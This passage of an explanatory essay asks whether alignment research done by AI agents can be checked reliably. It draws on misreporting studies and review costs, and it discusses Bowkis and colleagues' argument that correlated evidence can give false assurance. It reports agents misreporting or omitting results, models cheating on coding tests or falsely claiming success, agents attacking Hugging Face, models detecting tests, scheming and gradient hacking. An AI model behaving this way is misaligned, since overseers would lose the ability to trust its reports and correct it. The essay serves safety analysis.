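These misreporting rates come from models several generations old, and running a model differently could change them a lot. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, helper agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught all five before the final draft. The researchers found no fabricated results in either finished paper. The newer models in Epoch's test didn't obviously invent results either, but they left out facts that would have changed a reader's conclusion. If this is a trend, checking individual numbers will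 become less useful, and reviewers will need to spend more time looking for what a report omits.

### Who has time to check?

In all of these studies, people with the right knowledge found serious errors. They often needed to see the code or the agents' reasoning, and in the most careful study the checking took days. But they could always understand the research. Reviewers knew what a good experiment looked like, and in Epoch's test they also had a better method to compare the work with. The studies therefore support the idea that experts can check AI research at or below their own level, but provide little evidence about research above it.

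Even at that level, there may not be enough experts. Zhang and colleagues spent about $9 per paper, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, reports costs as low as $15 for a fully automated paper. Anthropic paid people $150 an hour in its August study, so eight hours of checking at that rate would cost $1,200. A developer could produce 80 to about 130 papers for the cost of checking one carefully.

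The FARS study ran into a similar limit. Its system produced a paper about every two and a half hours. Tang and colleagues chose 88 reviewers from 583 applicants, but only 55 submitted a review, and 26 papers still had no reviews after three weeks. More reviewers might have helped, since hundreds of other people had volunteered, but these papers came from a single system running for less than three weeks.

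Scientific publishing is also under pressure. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose about 4% in October, the limit's first month, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

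This is only indirect evidence about alignment research. arXiv's moderators decide whether a paper is suitable for the site, which takes much less work than deciding whether it is right. The figures also don't separate papers written by AI from those written by people, and some of the growth would have happened without AI. Unlike arXiv, an AI developer controls how many agents it runs, so it could produce only as much research as its experts can check. But it would then give up much of the speed that automation was supposed to provide.

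## Could research that passes every check still give false assurance?

In the studies so far, experts could usually find what was wrong with AI-written research if they had enough time and could see the files. Bowkis and colleagues, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, doubt that such checking will be enough for alignment. They argued in May 2026 that a developer could check its automated research extensively, find nothing seriously wrong, and still deploy a misaligned system.

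Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming, and worry that people will think they have aligned the next system when they haven't. They set aside two better-known ways the plan could fail. The AIs could be scheming and sabotage the work, or nobody might find a way to align the next system, in which case people would at least know they had failed.

### The argument in six steps

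1. The developer needs an overall safety assessment that shows a low risk of scheming and is also calibrated. Among systems that it rates at a 1% risk, about 1% should turn out to be scheming.
2. Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear success criteria and which people systematically misjudge.
3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AI systems do it.
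4. These errors will probably be harder to spot in AI research than in human research.
5. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. In alignment, the first sign of one could be a misaligned system doing serious harm.
6. AI researchers must therefore do these tasks well the first time, and nobody has a reliable way to train them to.

This is an argument that the plan could fail, with no estimate of how likely that is. Its only experimental evidence is what other researchers had already published. It would be much weaker if people judged the tasks in step 2 fairly well, or if their mistakes mostly cancelled out.

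Bowkis and colleagues expect people to do most of these tasks at first. Agents would run experiments and look for bad behaviour, while people chose the targets and put the assessment together. Later, agents would invent their own measures of alignment and increasingly write the assessments too. People would then judge the work roughly as a funding body judges the results of a grant. A flaw in a measure that an agent invented would affect all the research that used it.

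### What a test reveals about the next model

One of the two tasks that concern them most is judging what a stand-in measurement implies about a future model. Suppose a new model answers honestly in 10,000 test conversations. Someone has to decide how much this reveals about whether the model would lie when lying would help it and nobody could detect the lie.

There is some evidence that existing tests are poor measures of alignment. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. If a test gives the same result for a model known to be misaligned, a good result on it is very weak evidence that a model is aligned.

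Tests can also leave out the behaviour that matters. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Standard alignment tests didn't measure most of the behaviours involved, and safety researchers hadn't singled them out as especially worrying. The team reproduced the behaviours, but wrote that they succeeded only because they knew what to look for. They then worked on agents that can bring out a behaviour once somebody has described it, but people still have to think of the behaviour first.

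### Ten papers and one assumption

The other task is combining related evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. Together they seem to make scheming very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If that theory is wrong, the papers could all be wrong in the same direction, even if every experiment was sound.

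Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones below are invented for illustration. Suppose that, before anyone studies the next system, there is a 20% chance it is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a non-scheming system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time, so each pass halves the odds that the system is scheming. Out of 1,000 equally likely cases, the system is scheming in 200.

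If the tests are independent, the system passes all ten in every one of the 800 safe cases and in 200/1,024, or about 0.2, of the scheming ones. The chance that a system with ten passes is scheming is then

0.2 / (800 + 0.2) ≈ 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false every system passes. The assumption is false in 20 of the 200 scheming cases, and the system passes in all 20. In the other 180 the tests work, and it passes in about 0.2. The chance of scheming is now

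20.2 / (800 + 20.2) ≈ 2.5%,

which is about a hundred times higher.

Ten more papers with the same assumption would hardly change the risk, because the 20 cases would pass their tests too. If a study of the assumption itself reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 0.3%.

Someone who knows about the shared assumption can do this calculation, but many links between papers will be unknown. Agents may share weights and training data, reviewers may share biases, and fields may share methods. Papers can even be dependent as a group when every pair of them is independent. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this would fail at the same time.

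Relying on a few key papers would make the calculation easier, but if an agent picks them, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. Another agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the rest. This would give people much less to read, but it might not expose a shared mistake, because a good summary of research with a false assumption could contain the same assumption.

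Readers of a summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted online recognised the problem from finance, where investors often get into trouble by treating related risks as independent. One cited the Gaussian copula, a formula that analysts used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. The analysts had estimated how closely the risks were related using data from a period when house prices had only risen. The reader thought better ways of combining the evidence probably wouldn't have helped, because all of it came from the same period and nobody had an incentive to question that. If so, alignment researchers will need people who question how the problem is framed, as well as better statistics.

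### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more hidden errors in AI research than in human research, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

The volume of work is probably the best-supported reason that research could pass every check and still give false assurance. AI systems produce more research, so there are more errors in total, and reviewers may feel pressure to hurry. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people see about 0.0001% of all agent activity, or less. These monitors look for harmful behaviour, so the figures don't show how carefully people check research results. But the paper also quotes a developer's admission that teams "may accept code changes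 they don't fully understand".

Some evidence also suggests that AI research is more correlated than human research. In Anthropic's April study, agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas. Using another company's model may not help much, since Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude. This evidence is still quite thin. Human researchers also read the same papers and follow the same fashions, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI systems share more of the errors that matter for a safety assessment than humans do.

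Optimisation pressure is the tendency of training to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. The mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is an example of training that favoured approval over quality. The evidence that this happens in research is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These results show that models misreport difficult work, but the developers caught them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they predict that this will change.

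They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to a model that it is being tested. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test even if the file had a harmless name. It is still a conjecture that this will spoil important safety tests without anyone noticing.

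The remaining reason, which is almost entirely conjecture, is that aligning superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb learned from vast amounts of data. If so, people couldn't find errors in them even in principle. A proof checker such as Lean would help if the argument were mathematical, but probably not if it depended on a judgement about evidence.

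### Why trial and error may not help

Scientific errors have often lasted a long time. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because its ideas had testable consequences and a wrong prediction did no great harm. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where ideas are harder to test with high confidence.

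Researchers learn most by trying something in full and measuring what happens, but for many alignment questions this would be dangerous. Charlie Griffin, who contributed to the paper, had explained this problem a month earlier in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Alignment researchers can run plenty of safer experiments, but these are less direct, so someone has to judge what they imply.

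Research on making AI more capable mostly avoids this problem. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that developers can ultimately judge whether such research is working by revenue, and later perhaps by chip and electricity production. If it fails, they can try again. The reader saw a risk that alignment research is inherently harder to automate, however much effort people put into it.

Developers still learn from alignment failures. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and researchers have since studied the attack on Hugging Face. So trial and error works as long as people notice a failure and can recover from it. It stops working once a system is capable enough to cause irreversible harm, or to hide a failure until it can cause such harm. Nobody knows exactly when that will be, and developers also have no safe way to test whether the next system has reached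 that point.

### Training on easier tasks

If people can't reliably judge a task, training an agent on their approval won't teach it to do the task well. Developers could instead train the agent on something easier to grade and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might learn enough about how models behave to design a better test.

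But the agent would learn only how models behave in the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, it could become very good at predicting their flawed results. To find out whether it had learned to design better tests, people would have to judge its designs, which they already couldn't do.

Some people hope that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will solve this, because models have already become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so ordinary human feedback can explain the improvement. This seems right, but skills might still carry over to harder judgements. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge the results.

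### Splitting up hard ones

Scalable oversight is meant to provide a better way to check research, often by dividing a hard question into easier ones. A safety assessment might depend on questions such as "How relevant is this experiment on a deliberately misaligned model to the system we want to deploy?" Experts may disagree about that too. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but we don't yet know whether this is true of alignment research.

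The answers then have to be combined. In debate, a claim is split into steps, much like a logical proof, so a judge can reject it after finding one bad step. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, and Bowkis and colleagues think no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily. Their criticism doesn't come from hostility to debate, which one of them, Geoffrey Irving, proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

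Another of the four, Pfau, now works on scalable oversight at the research organisation Resolution. In a follow-up to some debate experiments, he looked at why it helps to generate more criticisms and rebuttals. Most of the benefit came from averaging over them. Choosing the strongest ones made little difference, except in one setting with programming problems. Averaging removes random variation between critics, but it doesn't remove a blind spot they all share.

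Researchers can at least study these problems safely. Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying oversight methods on non-experts, with experts supplying the right answers, and having one team hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find. Both resemble tests that Leike discussed at OpenAI and, like those tests, can't count errors that nobody recognises.

### Judgement calls throughout the work

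In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that most alignment research can be scored or checked by experts, and that decisions requiring research taste are a small part of it. Pfau disagreed in a comment he left on the post before the paper came out, arguing that fuzzy judgements run through the whole research process, so nobody can pick them out and audit them separately. An agent that writes a new codebase makes dozens of these judgements, including how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention, and checking them all would take far too long.

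This is also a problem for Carlsmith's approach of automating experiments first and conceptual work later, since the experiments would already involve a lot of unexamined judgement. In Epoch AI's test, for example, the agents had a score to improve but also decided which runs to report.

Pfau also thinks people can trust human science mainly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, so a field that relied on one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose this protection. He expects models' judgement to become less reliable as they surpass human abilities. Models can now learn from many human examples of a clear plot or a good explanation of a proof. Beyond human level, training would rely more on people's preferences, which are a weaker guide.

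Leike agreed that correlated errors were worth worrying about. But he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice such errors and change the agents' instructions. He also thought that most of the small judgement calls don't matter much, and that developers could train a human-level researcher on data from human alignment researchers without needing it to generalise far beyond them.

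He is probably right that most of the judgment calls don't matter, but it is hard to know which ones do. Even a choice as minor as a file name can matter if the model under test can read it. Changing an agent's instructions fixes only the errors that somebody has noticed. Data from human researchers would help agents reach the human level, but the agents would presumably learn the researchers' blind spots too.

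Pfau replied that an agent's judgement could become too good in ways people can't understand. An agent that does many papers' worth of work in a week will develop a feel for which ideas are promising, as experienced scientists do, and may be just as unable to explain it. People would then have to let the agent direct the research on the basis of judgements it can't explain, or give up much of the speed.

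### How well do the replies work?

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same faults. People would also have to rely on indirect tests and combine related evidence, so handing the work back to them wouldn't make a safety assessment reliable. But this doesn't make an AI-written assessment any more trustworthy. If neither people nor AI systems can produce a reliable assessment yet, the better conclusion is that the next system should be delayed.

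Increasing capability in small steps is a more promising answer, because people and their current AI researchers may still be able to follow the work. The new system will also be less capable than the current one for most of its training, which might give developers time to shape its values. Small steps help with the worry about arguments that nobody can follow, but much less with a shared assumption, which could be wrong at every step. If Mowshowitz is right that a method may work only on models too weak to get around it, each success would look like further evidence for the method until it failed.

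Replicating a result doesn't help if the test is faulty, but using different methods can. In the example with ten papers, suppose five depend on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently has a 10% chance of being false. The chance of scheming then falls from 2.5% to about 0.4% with the same number of papers. That is a good reason to deliberately use different methods, and perhaps different companies' models. But the improvement depends on the two assumptions being unrelated, which is again hard to know.

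Software could make some of the links easier to see. One participant in the discussion of the Bowkis and colleagues summary had been building an interface in which the hypothesis of each AI-run project is recorded in advance, and a script repeats the work in one click. The interface also shows which projects use the same dataset, so that a problem with the data casts doubt on all of them. A "falsifier" agent could try to prove each project wrong. The participant hadn't yet found a version good enough to replace their usual way of working. The interface would also show only the links that somebody had thought to record, and a replication script doesn't catch a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct experiment.

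Another reader thought the paper gave too much attention to false confidence and too little to bad evidence. This reader argued that people will know some AI research is sloppy, so they will trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. In this reader's view, the main harm would be lost productivity.

People do discount sources they don't trust, but the result depends on how they apply the discount. Suppose they are so suspicious that each favourable paper reduces the odds of scheming by only 10%, when it would otherwise have halved them. After 66 papers, they would still put the risk at about 0.02%. The FARS system produced a paper every two and a half hours, and at that rate 66 papers take about a week. To avoid this, people have to limit how much the whole body of research can persuade them, however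 large it gets. To know where to set the limit, they would need some idea of what the papers have in common.

An engineer who tests physical AI systems thought that part of the problem was easier than the paper suggests. People in the engineer's field list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many the tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they have missed. This replaces one big judgement about whether the system behaves acceptably with many smaller measurements. The engineer conceded that this doesn't solve the problem of related evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment at all. The hardest part would be systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them. This is a large exception, since Pistillo and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to recognise tests and change their behaviour.

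Other people hope AI systems will do something more ambitious than assess the next model. One reader imagined them doing centuries of human work in years to develop a complete theory of alignment, and thought the paper's criticisms wouldn't apply to that. But somebody would have to decide whether the theory was right before relying on it, and a theory full of unfamiliar concepts would be harder to judge than a set of experiments.

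In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing suitable tasks. They cite the paper by Bowkis and colleagues and describe their project as comparatively safe to automate, because they use benchmarks chosen in advance to decide whether a fix works. They contrast it with hard-to-supervise work such as scalable oversight and eliciting what a model knows. Leike, who also works at Anthropic, had listed scalable oversight among the areas with a usable score. Both descriptions can be right, because researchers can score an oversight method, but only on questions whose answers they know.

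Starting with tasks like these is sensible, and lets agents do useful work while people look for better ways to supervise the rest. But it means accepting that the argument holds for the harder tasks.
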